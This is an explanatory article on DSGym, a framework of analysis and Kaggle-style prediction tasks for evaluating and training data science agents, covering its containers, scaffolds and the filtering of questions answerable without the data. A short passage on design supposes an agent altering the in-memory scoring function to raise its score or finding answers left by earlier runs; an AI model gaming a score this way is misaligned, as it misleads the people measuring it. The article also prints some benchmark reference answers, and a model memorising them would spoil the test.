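# DSGym: Together AI's framework for evaluating and training data science agents

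## What DSGym is and what was released

DSGym is an open framework for testing and training data science agents, which are AI systems that answer questions about data or build predictive models by writing code, running it and reading the output. Researchers from Stanford, Together AI, Duke and Harvard published it in January 2026. In machine learning, a "gym" is an environment where a program can repeatedly act, see the result and receive a score. DSGym includes 1,086 tasks, software for running agents on them, and a procedure for turning records of the agents' work into training data. The researchers used that procedure to train a small model, which Together AI announced as state of the art among open-source models.

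### How a data science agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes a data science agent when another program runs the code it writes and returns the output to the model.

Suppose an agent is given the Titanic passenger list and asked how many percentage points higher the survival rate was in first class than in third, to one decimal place. The list is a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the values, and has 891 rows, one per passenger. In its first turn, the agent writes two lines of Python that load the file and print the column names. The output shows that the class column is called "Pclass" and that "Survived" holds a 1 or a 0. In the second turn, the agent groups the rows by class and averages the survival column, which gives 0.6296 for first class and 0.2424 for third. It then subtracts and answers 38.7. If it had guessed a column name wrong,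 Python would have returned an error, and the agent would have needed another turn to fix it.

The scaffold is the program that connects the model to the file. It sends the model its instructions, extracts the code from the reply, runs it and returns the output for the next turn. Some scaffolds have the model follow a single line of work, as here. Others develop several candidate solutions in parallel and return to an earlier one when a later one does worse. The same model can score quite differently under two scaffolds, so a fair comparison between models must use the same scaffold.

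A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, code, outputs and final answer. Researchers read trajectories to find out where an agent went wrong. They can also train another model to imitate the good ones, and DSGym trains its own model this way.

DSGym also uses the same Titanic file for its other kind of task, prediction. Kaggle is a website that has run machine learning competitions since 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017, according to the Packt handbook *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. In a typical competition, the organiser publishes one set of data with the answers and another without them. For the Titanic, the second set lists 418 further passengers whose fate entrants have to predict. Entrants train a model on the first set, apply it to the second and upload their predictions. Kaggle scores these against the hidden answers and ranks the entrant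 on a public leaderboard. An agent can enter in the same way, and its rank shows how it compares with the people who competed. Prediction tasks are much more open than analysis questions, where an answer such as 38.7 is either right or wrong, because a set of predictions can nearly always be improved.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different agents can sit the same test.

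### What the authors wanted to fix

*DSGym* (2026), Together AI's announcement of the release, says that the many existing data science benchmarks test isolated skills in different environments, so connecting an agent to several of them takes a lot of work and the results are hard to compare fairly. If one benchmark runs an agent's code with newer libraries than another, or expects answers in a different layout, a gap between two scores may have nothing to do with skill at data analysis. DSGym puts every task into one format (data files, a prompt, a scoring metric and some descriptive information) and runs the code in containers, which are isolated environments with the software already installed.

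A more serious complaint is that high scores may not reflect an ability to analyze data. The Titanic survival rates appear in countless tutorials, and a model that has read enough of them could answer 38.7 without opening the file. *DSGym* found this problem in existing benchmarks. Its lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML says that some questions "can be answered from memory or common patterns without opening the files". A high score on such questions shows that a model remembers or guesses well, but it is poor evidence of how the model would handle a file that nobody has written about, which is what matters to people with their own data.

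The DSGym paper also criticizes the older collections as narrow, with few tasks that require specialist scientific knowledge. A biologist's question tends to depend on conventions that the data file does not explain and that general statistical skill does not supply, such as which of several similar columns gives the cell type.

### The tasks

The collection, DSGym-Tasks, has 972 analysis questions and 114 prediction competitions. Most of it comes from four older benchmarks:

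- QRData, with questions of statistics and cause and effect, many of them from textbooks
- DAEval, with short questions about data files and strict rules for the form of the answer
- DABStep, with questions about financial data that take several steps and several sources
- MLE-bench Lite, a smaller version of a set of Kaggle competitions that OpenAI put together to test machine learning engineering

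DSGym removes faulty questions from this older material, along with questions that models could answer without the data. It also adds two collections of its own, DSBio and DSPredict.

| Source | What the tasks are | Number | New with DSGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRData | Statistical and causal questions | 251 | No |
| DAEval | Short questions about data files | 181 | No |
| DABStep, easy | Financial data, few steps | 72 | No |
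| DABStep, hard | Financial data, many steps | 378 | No |
| DSBio | Bioinformatics questions from published studies | 90 | Yes |
| **All data analysis** | | **972** | |
| MLE-bench Lite | Kaggle competitions | 22 | No |
| DSPredict-Easy | Kaggle competitions, mostly for practice | 38 | Yes |
| DSPredict-Hard | Kaggle competitions, mostly more demanding | 54 | Yes |
| **All data prediction** | | **114** | |

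The DSGym paper gives the two totals and the sizes of its own collections. The counts for QRData, DAEval and DABStep can be worked out from the percentages it reports. For example, GPT-5 scored 61.75% on QRData, which is 155 right answers out of 251, and 28.31% on the hard part of DABStep, which is 107 out of 378. Most of the QRData and DAEval percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions at these sizes, and the five analysis counts add up to exactly 972. A few percentages don't fit, perhaps because some runs did not finish.

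Only 182 of the 1,086 tasks, about a sixth, are new. DABStep supplies 450 of the 972 analysis questions, nearly half, so an average over all of them would depend heavily on how well an agent handles financial records. The DSGym paper reports results for each source separately, which avoids this problem.

DSBio consists of 90 questions on specialist science. Of these, 56 concern single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. Another 21 are about genetics, and 13 are about spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity to positions in a tissue. One question asks which of three named genes is the most active in one type of breast cell compared with another.

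The easy half of DSPredict consists almost entirely of practice competitions from Kaggle's Playground Series. The rest is two classic beginner exercises, predicting who survived the Titanic and predicting house prices. Tasks in the hard half include recognising individual humpback whales in photographs, forecasting traffic to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages, and predicting how chemical compounds change gene activity in single cells. Some of the hard half's datasets exceed ten gigabytes.

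### The release and the people behind it

The paper came out as a preprint on 22 January 2026, and Together AI's announcement followed on 26 January. Fan Nie is the first of the paper's nine authors and James Zou is the last. The others, in alphabetical order, are Federico Bianchi, Harper Hua, Yongchan Kwon, Zhenting Qi, Owen Queen, Junlin Wang and Shang Zhu. Nie is a master's student at Stanford, advised by Zou. Zou is an associate professor of biomedical data science there and also works with Together AI, which AI Engineer's speaker page *James Zou* lists as his affiliation for a 2026 conference.

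DSGym's code is in a public GitHub repository. The bioinformatics questions, *DSBio* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), have their own page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the material, even commercially, as long as the copyright notice stays with it.

The release also includes the trained model, Qwen3-4B-DSGym-SFT-2k. It started as Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and was then trained to imitate 2,000 trajectories made in DSGym, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is small compared with Qwen3-Coder, a model in the same tests that has 480 billion parameters.

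Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. GPT-5 and Claude are proprietary, and outsiders can use them only through their makers' services. Together AI calls the open-weight models "open-source" in its announcement. Strictly, that term means more than open weights, since a developer can publish a model's parameters and keep the training data and code private.

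*DSGym* appeared at two of the field's main conferences, ICLR and ICML, under slightly different titles. ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro from 23 to 27 April (Stanford AI Lab, 2026). Its programme lists the paper with the subtitle "A Standardized and Holistic Framework for Advancing Data Science Agents" but names no track or workshop. A workshop seems likelier than the main conference, because ICML accepted the paper afterwards and does not normally take work already published in another conference's proceedings. The ICML poster session was in Seoul on 9 July. By then the authors had reworded the abstract's sentence about their 4-billion-parameter model, a change that affects how much they claim for it.

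Acceptance at ICML means outside reviewers read the paper and thought it sound enough to present. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so the scores are still self-reported.

Together AI has a commercial interest in some of these results, because customers pay it to run and fine-tune AI models on its servers. In its overview of its ICML papers, Together AI (2026) invites visitors to see how the research shows up in its platform, "from fine-tuning to production inference" (inference is the running of a finished model). Showing that 2,000 machine-made examples can bring a small open-weight model level with much larger proprietary ones would be good advertising for this business. That is a reason to check the numbers carefully, but hardly a reason to dismiss them, since outsiders can download the model and test it.

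### What the authors claim

The DSGym paper claims that its tests require the data. The team removed questions that models could answer without the data files, so a good score on the rest should reflect real analysis. How far that holds depends on how the team did the filtering, because a question that one group of models could not answer without the file may still be easy for a model with a better memory.

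The paper also claims that leading models do poorly when the work becomes scientific or the prediction task becomes hard. No model tested answered even half of the DSBio questions correctly, and models very rarely won medals in the hard Kaggle competitions. The models date from between August 2024 and November 2025, so these results describe performance at the time the paper appeared. Whether the weakness lasts depends partly on its cause. Missing knowledge of biology, a time limit that cuts off the training of a large model, and a tendency to stop at the first result that works would each need a different remedy.

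The claim for the small model is the boldest and vaguest of the three. In its January announcement, Together AI said the model had "state-of-the-art performance among open-source models", and it repeated the claim on 30 June. Taken literally, the phrase covers every open-weight model, including some with more than a hundred times as many parameters. It could also mean only models of about the same size, or only models trained specifically for data science. Leading all open-weight models would be a remarkable result for 2,000 training examples, while leading either narrower group would be useful but much less surprising.

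## Running an agent in DSGym

The scores behind these claims all come from agents working in the same software, on tasks stored in the same format.

### The task object

That format is the task object, a record in JSON, which is widely used for structured data. In their paper, Together AI and its university partners write it as (D, P, M, Z):

- D is the data files, such as a CSV table or an .h5ad file, a usual format for single-cell gene activity
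- P is the prompt, with the question or instruction and any background
- M is the metric, meaning the rule for scoring the answer and any settings it needs
- Z is the metadata, which records whether the task is analysis or prediction, its field and some keywords

One of the DAEval questions uses the Titanic passenger list again. The agent must delete every passenger without a recorded cabin, fill in missing ages with the median age of all passengers, and report the number of rows left and the median used. D is the passenger list, and P is the question with its rules for writing the answer. M compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, which is 204 rows and a median of 36.0. The keywords in Z include "Missing Values Handling", so researchers can select tasks of this kind and see how a model does on them.

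In a prediction task, D holds both the training data and the test data, and M is the competition's measure of accuracy. DSGym excludes purely textual questions because answering them doesn't require a data file. It also excludes tasks that end in a chart, which the paper leaves for later work.

### One run from start to finish

A manager program, running in its own container, starts a fresh container, called a worker, for the agent. The manager picks a worker with the libraries the task needs, gives the agent read-only access to the data files, and adds a separate folder where the agent can save its own files. The worker runs a kernel for Jupyter, notebook software that many data scientists use. The kernel is the Python process that runs each piece of code and keeps the variables in memory for the next.

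The model then receives two prompts. The first tells it to act as an expert data scientist and sets the working rules. The second gives the question, a description of the data and the folder where the files are. For analysis tasks, the second prompt also suggests libraries, such as pandas for handling tables and DoWhy for causal questions.

In each turn, the model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and Python code between another. DSGym runs the code in the kernel and returns the output, including any error messages. In the Titanic task, an agent might remove the 687 passengers with no cabin listed in one turn and calculate the median age of the remaining 204 in the next. It then writes 204 and 36.0 between answer tags. In a prediction task, the agent saves its predictions to submission.csv, checks the file's format and writes a short summary. A separate process collects the answer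 or the file and scores it.

The paper calls the tag around the code "code" in the main text and "python" in the appendix's prompts. A program built from the main text would run no code with those prompts, because it would look for the wrong tag. The appendix is probably the better guide, since it prints the prompts that the authors used.

### What each part is for

Because the kernel keeps its memory between turns, the agent doesn't have to reload the data each time, which could take minutes for a ten-gigabyte Kaggle dataset. It can also reuse a model it trained in an earlier turn without having saved a copy. But mistakes stay in memory too, so if the agent accidentally overwrites the age column in its second turn, every later turn uses the damaged column.

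DSGym starts each run in a new container to keep runs from affecting one another. Otherwise an agent might find files left by an earlier agent, possibly including the answer. Each container also has its own processor, memory and time limits, which the user can set, so code that runs out of memory stops only its own run.

Making the data read-only prevents one agent from changing a task for the next. Analysts often clean a table and save it over the original. If an agent did that in the Titanic task, the next agent would find 204 passengers in the file instead of 891 and calculate the wrong survival rates.

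Scoring runs in a separate process because Python code can change functions already in memory. In a shared process, an agent could alter the scoring function, by accident or to raise its own score.

Different fields need different libraries, some of which require conflicting versions of the same software. DSGym therefore offers several kinds of worker, so that a biology task, for example, runs in a container with biology libraries. The developers had to predict which libraries agents would need, because the agents could not install any themselves. Missing libraries spoiled some of the published runs.

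Workers can also run in parallel, and according to the DSGym paper, the framework can handle hundreds of runs at once. If an agent used the full ten hours allowed for each of the 54 hard Kaggle competitions, running them one after another would take more than three weeks. Parallel runs also help researchers generate thousands of trajectories for training.

### The settings behind the published scores

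| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | DSGym's default, similar to CodeAct |
| Temperature | 0 |
| Tools | All off, including web search |
| Plotting | Forbidden by the prompt |
| Pace | One step per turn |
| Time limits for Kaggle tasks | 10 hours in total, 2 hours for each code execution |

CodeAct is a 2024 design in which the model acts by writing Python instead of choosing from a fixed list of commands. In DSGym's version, one model follows one line of work, without a second model to plan or check it.

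Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely continuation, but results can still vary between runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 15 customer-service tasks at temperature 0. The score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that failed in the first run succeeded in the second. Some of that change may come from the simulated customer, which was also a language model. DSGym's tables give one score per model and test, with no margin of error, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

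With web search on, an agent could look up the winning solution to an old Kaggle competition or the published study behind a DSBio question. Plotting is banned because DSGym returns only text to the model. A human analyst would usually start by looking at a chart. Several of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, can read images, so they could have used charts if DSGym had returned them.

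The one-step rule makes the agent look at each result before it continues. How much that helps may depend on the model. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in spatial transcriptomics. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26% of problems when it took a single step and 50% when it took six or more. Grok 4 solved between 27% and 31% regardless of how many steps it took. The models chose their own number of steps, so the extra steps may not have caused the better results.

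The time limits come from Together AI's announcement, which does not describe the hardware. The hardware matters as much as the time limits, because a GPU can train an image model many times faster than a CPU. The prompts in the paper mention neither time limit, so an agent that starts training a large model is not warned that its code will stop after two hours.

Two small models in the paper's comparison are exceptions to the common setup. Datamind-7B ran with its developers' own prompt, and Jupyter Agent's scores come from its original report.

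### Adding tasks, tools and scaffolds

To add a task, a user writes its four parts in JSON and puts it in a dataset. In DSGym, a dataset is a group of tasks that share a field and a scoring method. If the task needs unusual software, the user also supplies a container image, the template from which a worker starts.

A tool is a Python function that the user registers and the agent can call from its own code. The release includes web search as an example, and a biologist might add a function that looks up genes in a reference database. To use a new scaffold, the user replaces the agent component, which takes the run's history and returns the next piece of reasoning and action. The tasks and scoring stay the same, so the user can compare two scaffolds with the same model.

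Writing a question with a single answer that a program can check is harder than putting it into the right format. For example, the Titanic question asks for the median age of "all passengers", which is 28.0 for the full list, but its reference answer is 36.0, the median after the deletion. An agent could reasonably answer 28.0 and be marked wrong.

### Similar environments

*MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger environment for biomedical coding, with 72,413 tasks, most of them queries to databases of patient records. Like DSGym, it runs many tasks at once in isolated containers, but it gives agents more help with technical problems. The model can rewrite a reply that fails to run, the environment translates error messages into plain language, and agents can install missing libraries. Scores should therefore depend less on software problems than in DSGym,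 but runs are harder to reproduce if agents install whichever version of a library is current.

*MLE-Dojo* (2025) covers more than 200 Kaggle competitions and differs from DSGym mainly in its feedback. An agent has 15 steps and 12 hours. Within those limits it can submit predictions as often as it likes, and after each submission it learns what share of human competitors it has beaten. An agent that ranks 200th out of 1,000 gets a reward of 1 − 200/1,000, or 0.8. DSGym's agents see no official score during a run and have to judge their work by testing it on training data they have held back. Frequent rewards help train an agent by trial and error, but they make a test more lenient because the agent can keep adjusting its predictions to the score. *MLE-Dojo* also counts the better of two runs on each task.

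### How much the scaffold changes a score

A DSGym score reflects the combination of a model, a scaffold and a set of limits. The most direct evidence of how much the scaffold matters comes from DABStep's financial questions. *DS-STAR* (2025) presents a scaffold in which separate agents describe the data files and check the plan at each step. On the hard questions, the model DeepSeek-V3 scored 28.57% with DS-STAR and 16.40% with another scaffold, Open Data Scientist. On the 72 easy questions, it got four fewer right with DS-STAR.

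GPT-5 scored 43.12% on the hard questions in *DS-STAR* and 28.31% in DSGym. The scaffold may not explain the whole gap, because the two teams may have set GPT-5 up differently. But the gap is larger than Claude Sonnet 4.5's nine-point lead over GPT-5 inside DSGym, so comparing GPT-5's *DS-STAR* score with Claude's DSGym score would make GPT-5 look like the better model.

The effect is even larger in biology. Workman and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 146 problems in three scaffolds. It scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 61.7% in a scaffold made by LatchBio, the researchers' employer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Opus in the basic scaffold, but it scored 45.1% in Claude Code, higher than Opus in the basic one. With LatchBio's scaffold, Opus rose from 33.3% to 65.9% on clustering but only from 52.9% to 57.4% on spatial analysis.

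In both comparisons, the winning scaffold was the researchers' own, and they may have tuned it to this kind of problem. Comparisons of general-purpose scaffolds for software engineering have found smaller effects on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) likewise found that success differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

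Even in coding, though, the scaffold's effect isn't always small. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold (or "harness") and 55.4% in Claude Code. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), found that more complicated scaffolds were not reliably better, which gives some support to DSGym's simple default. A simple scaffold is also easier for others to copy, but a low score in it may understate what the same model could do in a system built for the task.

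Even a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. With the basic scaffold that Workman and colleagues used, the two Grok models made about seven formatting errors per problem and GPT-5.2 made none. All 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit came from the Grok models, and all failed.

Rankings can also change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. It estimated this consistency at 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 for a test of using websites, though with wide margins of error. It recommends testing models in several scaffolds. DSGym's software allows this, but the published comparison uses the default scaffold, so it cannot show whether Kimi K2, which led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by one question on DSBio, would still lead in another scaffold.

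## Removing questions that can be answered without the data

A shared scaffold makes scores easier to compare, but the scores measure data analysis only if agents need the data to answer the questions. Benchmark designers usually assume that answering a question about a file requires the file. Together AI and its university partners tested this by removing the files.

### Answering with the files withheld

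The researchers ran agents with and without the data files on QRData, DAEval and DiscoveryBench, which is not part of DSGym. Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2025) built DiscoveryBench to test whether language models can find and check hypotheses using only the datasets they receive. One of their sample questions is about urban land use and introduced plants in Catalonia.

Without the files, accuracy fell by an average of 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval. These are probably percentages of the original score rather than percentage points, though the DSGym paper does not specify. Leading models get about 90% on DAEval with the files, so a fall of 86.8 points would leave them with about 3%, which does not fit the paper's description of what remained as "substantial accuracy".

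| Benchmark | Accuracy lost without the files | Accuracy that survives |
|---|---|---|
| QRData | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| DiscoveryBench | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| DAEval | 86.8% | 13.2% |

On this reading, a model that scores 60% on QRData with the files would score about 36% without them. On DAEval, a model's score would fall from 90% to about 12%. The paper treats all three benchmarks as evidence of a "pervasive" problem, but the problem is much weaker on DAEval, where most questions seem to need the data.

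James Zou later said in a talk, recorded in AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026), that agents can solve "up to 20 to 50%" of all tasks in some of these benchmarks without the data. The comparable figures here are 36% for QRData, which is within that range, and 12% for DAEval, which is below it.

Much of the difference between the benchmarks may come from the form of the questions. Many QRData questions are multiple choice, and guessing at random among three options gives a score of 33%, close to QRData's 36%. DAEval often asks for a value to a set number of decimal places, which is nearly impossible to guess. A good part of QRData's accuracy without the data could therefore come from lucky guesses. Reporting a random-guessing score next to each result would have helped separate luck from knowledge.

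### Guessing and remembering

In its announcement, Together AI attributes answers given without the data to memorization, since models may have learned about the questions during training. The paper's explanation is broader, with one example of an agent guessing and another of an agent remembering.

In one example of guessing, a QRData question asks whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical (holding quantities) or categorical (holding labels). The agent reasoned that the column probably records whether someone smokes, and correctly answered "categorical" without running any code. But a column with that name could also hold the number of cigarettes someone smokes per day, and an agent that opened the file would answer correctly in either case.

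In the example of remembering, the question asks which group in a trial of acupuncture for migraine had the higher percentage of patients free of pain after 24 hours. The agent looked for data files, found none, and recognised the trial as a standard textbook example. It then typed the results into Python from memory, with 10 of 43 patients free of pain in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. The code returned 23.26% and 4.35%, and the agent correctly answered "treatment group".

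Researchers call this contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions or the material behind them. It can be hard to spot. The acupuncture trajectory contains code, output and a correct calculation, so a reviewer who checked only that the agent had run code would accept it as an analysis.

A correct answer alone rarely shows whether an agent guessed or remembered. The acupuncture question has only two likely answers, and most people would pick the treatment, so an agent that had never heard of the trial could also have got it right. The exact patient numbers are the evidence that the agent remembered the trial.

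One way to deal with prior knowledge is to vary how much of it an agent is given. *PhysGym* (2025) varies the background information given to agents that experiment on simulated physical systems to work out the laws behind them. If an agent succeeds with the full background but fails without it, researchers learn how much it relied on what it already knew. A similar test for QRData would rename the "smoke" column "x1", which would stop an agent from guessing by name but not from recognising a famous trial. Swapping the two groups' results in the file would catch an agent that answered from memory.

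DSGym deletes the questions that models can answer without the data and leaves the data unchanged. This is much less work than building new tests and suits existing benchmarks, but it makes them smaller.

### Reviewing the questions by hand

Before testing for shortcuts, the researchers checked every question in the older benchmarks for faults. In one QRData question, the agent had to choose the more likely cause-and-effect relationship, but options A and B were both "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain", so they deleted it.

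The team also deleted a DAEval question about whether vaccination rates differed significantly between countries that used different vaccines. The agent had to answer yes or no and give a p-value, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the vaccine groups did not really differ. The stored answer was only "no", so DSGym could not check the agent's p-value. If a question had only a typing error or a wrong rounding instruction, the team corrected it and kept it.

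Some doubtful questions survived the review, including the Titanic question with the disputed median age. Another DAEval question asks which numerical variable has the strongest correlation with countries' happiness scores. The reference answer is "Happiness Rank", which is the order of the same scores. Claude Sonnet 4 excluded the rank for this reason, answered GDP per capita and got no credit. The reference answer is defensible because the question's wording includes "all other numerical variables", but a careful analyst could easily get it wrong. A model could also answer the question correctly from the column names alone.

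A more intensive review of another benchmark also left faults. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, and it uses automatic tests to check each fix. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. It later audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and concluded that faults remained. The DSGym paper does not say how many people checked each question from the older benchmarks.

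### Taking a vote among five models

The researchers then gave the remaining questions to five leading models without the data files. If at least three of the five answered a question correctly, they classed it as shortcut-solvable and deleted it. The rule depends only on the models' answers, so it can remove questions they answered by guessing or from memory without the researchers having to determine which.

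The effect of the two stages is visible in the number of questions left:

| Source | Published size | Size in DSGym | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRData | 411 | 251 | 160 (39%) |
| DAEval | 257 | 181 | 76 (30%) |
| DABStep | 450 | 450 | 0 |

The published sizes are those of the full public benchmarks. The "removed" column combines broken questions with shortcut-solvable ones, but the split can be roughly estimated for DAEval. If five models answer 12% of 257 questions correctly without the files, they give about 154 right answers in total. The vote removes a question only if at least three models answer it correctly, so it can have removed at most about 51 questions. The other 25 or more removed questions must have been broken.

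DABStep seems to have lost no questions. The independent DS-STAR scores are consistent with the same 378 hard questions; GPT-5's 43.12%, for example, is 163 out of 378. The DSGym paper also adds "Verified" to the names of QRData and DAEval but not to DABStep, although Together AI's announcement lists DABStep among the refined datasets. Either the team did not run the filter on DABStep, or the filter found nothing to remove. The second explanation is plausible for the hard questions, since GPT-4o answered only 7.41% of them correctly even with the files, but less clearly so for the 72 easy ones.

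A second expert tried to solve each DSBio question from the prompt and the data, and the team accepted the question only if the two experts' solutions matched. This is a good way to find ambiguous questions, but it does not show whether someone could answer them without the data. The paper does not mention a vote on the DSBio questions.

Two of the paper's DSBio examples look guessable. One is the breast-cell question, whose three genes are ESR1, FOXA1 and GATA3. The cells are called LHS, for "luminal hormone-sensing", and ESR1 is the gene for an oestrogen receptor. A biologist would probably guess ESR1, which is the reference answer. The other asks which cell type best matches the largest cluster in a sample of the aorta. The answer is smooth muscle, which makes up much of the aorta's wall.

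Only 432 of the 972 analysis questions (44%), those from QRData and DAEval, clearly went through an effective filter. Withholding the files would make little sense for prediction tasks, because an agent needs the test data to know what to predict. For those tasks, the nearest equivalent to answering without the data is remembering public solutions to old Kaggle competitions.

### How often guessing deletes a good question

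The vote can delete a question that does need the data, because three models may guess right by chance. Suppose that each of the five models picks independently and at random, and that the chance of picking the right option is p. The probability that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which models are right. With three options, p is 1/3 and the terms are 40/243, 10/243 and 1/243, which add up to 51/243, or 21%.

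| Number of options | Deleted if models guess independently | Deleted if all models make the same guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% |

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. They train on much of the same text and so share many assumptions. If all five always made the same guess, the vote would be no better than asking one model.

Assumptions that the models share also affect which questions stay. If most models answer, without seeing the data, that a treatment worked, the vote will remove the questions where it did work and keep those where it failed. The remaining questions therefore lean towards surprising answers. This makes them useful for catching agents that ignore the data, but less typical of everyday analysis, where the expected answer is often correct.

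Deleting questions also makes scores slightly less precise, with no benefit if the questions were good. For a model that scores 60%, the 95% margin of error rises from about 5 points with 411 questions to about 6 points with 251.

Changing the number of votes needed to delete a question reduces one kind of error but increases another. If deletion required all five models to be right, random guessing would remove only 3% of two-option questions and 0.4% of three-option ones, but a question that four models had memorised would stay. If one right answer were enough, guessing would remove 97% of two-option questions and 87% of three-option ones. NVIDIA's *Easiness and Hallucination Filtering*, the documentation for a tool that builds multiple-choice tests, describes a similar vote on whether questions are too easy. Users of that tool set the threshold, and it can mark a question without removing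 it. Keeping the marked questions would let researchers compare scores with and without them.

Asking for a number would be a better remedy in many cases. If the acupuncture question asked for the percentage in each group, a model could still answer it from memory, but almost certainly not by guessing. A correct answer without the files would then be strong evidence of memorization.

### Memorised questions that stay in

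The filter can also make the opposite error and keep a question that some models can answer from memory. If only one or two of the five models can answer it without the files, the question stays in the benchmark and gives those models an advantage. Ten such questions would be worth four points on QRData, while the proprietary models in the paper's comparison all score within three points of one another.

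The rule guarantees only that the models' average score without the files is at most 40%, because no more than two of the five models answered any remaining question correctly. The average on QRData was already below that before the filtering, at about 36%. It must have fallen when the team removed the questions that most models got right, but the paper does not report the new figure.

Similar training data weakens the check here too. If five models were trained on much the same websites, the same textbook may be missing from all of their training data. A sixth model trained on that textbook could then answer questions from memory that none of the five could.

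Newer models are an even bigger problem, because a filter can only catch questions that its own models can answer. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests whether agents can find answers in a large collection of documents, so its developers removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. The models had memorised a "surprising breadth of historical financial statistics". One question was about Treasury yields in December 1995, to the nearest hundredth, which a model is unlikely to guess. The filter left 246 questions, but by the time of the write-up in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of these from memory too.

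DSGym's filter dates from January 2026 at the latest, so the same has probably happened to some of its questions. Publishing the benchmark adds to the risk, because developers of later models may collect its questions along with other web text. Repeating the vote with each new generation of models would help, but it would shrink the benchmark every time, and old scores would be comparable with new ones only if researchers recalculated them on the smaller set.

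Researchers can avoid much of this by simulating a new dataset for each test, so that no model can have memorised the results. But simulated data may lack the missing values, odd labels and unexplained columns that make real analysis difficult, and DSGym was meant to use tasks based on real files.

### The effect on scores

The researchers compared models' scores on QRData before and after the vote. Both versions of the dataset already excluded the broken questions, so they differed only in the shortcut-solvable ones. Every model scored lower after the vote, by up to about 21% of its earlier score. A 21% drop would take a model from 60% to about 47%.

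Some of the 21% fall would have happened even if every model had analysed the data properly, so it doesn't measure how much of a score came from shortcuts. Questions that models can answer without the files tend to be easy with the files too. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the vote removes 40. A model that always opens the files gets 36 of those 40 right, and 36 of the other 60. Its score falls from 72% to 60%, a relative drop of 17%, although it never took a shortcut.

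This could also explain why small open-weight models lost the most. The authors take the larger drop as a sign that these models depend more on shortcuts, which would be a little surprising, since larger models generally remember more. A simpler possibility is that small models struggle with hard analysis, so easy questions make up more of their right answers. Removing easy questions would then hurt small models most, whether or not they had used the data to answer those questions.

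The models fine-tuned in DSGym lost much less, which the authors interpret as less reliance on shortcuts. Imitating trajectories in which agents inspect the files could well reduce that reliance. But the training questions came partly from QRData's own datasets, so the fine-tuned models may instead have become better at the harder questions about familiar files. The researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the models without the files before and after training. If training reduced guessing, the fine-tuned models should decline to answer more often.

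### How complete the filtering is

In the talk published by AI Engineer, Zou said that the team had "carefully verified that there are no shortcuts in these tasks". In the lay summary for ICML, Together AI and its partners wrote only that DSGym removes "many" shortcut questions. The weaker claim is closer to what the filter can achieve, because a question can stay in when two of the five models answer it correctly without the data.

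No outside team seems to have published a check of the filter. The questions and software are public, so someone could fairly easily run a current model on the analysis questions without the files and compare its score with random guessing. The 450 DABStep questions and the 90 in DSBio would be the most useful to test first. If a model did much better than chance on those, part of its normal DSGym score could come from information in its training rather than from the files.

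## Testing agents on data analysis and bioinformatics questions

The analysis part of DSGym has 882 general questions, from DAEval, QRData and DABStep, and the 90 bioinformatics questions of DSBio.

### The general questions

An answer to one of DAEval's short questions is correct only if every part of it is right. On the Titanic question about missing cabins and ages, for example, Qwen3-Coder gave the right row count but the wrong median, so Together AI and its partners counted the whole answer as a failure.

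In a typical causal question in QRData, the agent gets two variables, such as pain in two parts of the body, and has to decide whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. A correlation coefficient can't answer this because it is the same in both directions. The agent has to find other evidence in the data or use background knowledge of the subject.

Hugging Face and the payments company Adyen created DABStep. According to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), its files contain 138,236 transactions, a table of fee rules, merchant reference data, and a manual of about 22,000 characters. An easy question may need only a count or an average, while a hard one might ask how much a particular merchant paid in fees in a particular month. To answer that, the agent has to find the rules that apply to each payment, calculate the fee and add it to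 the total.

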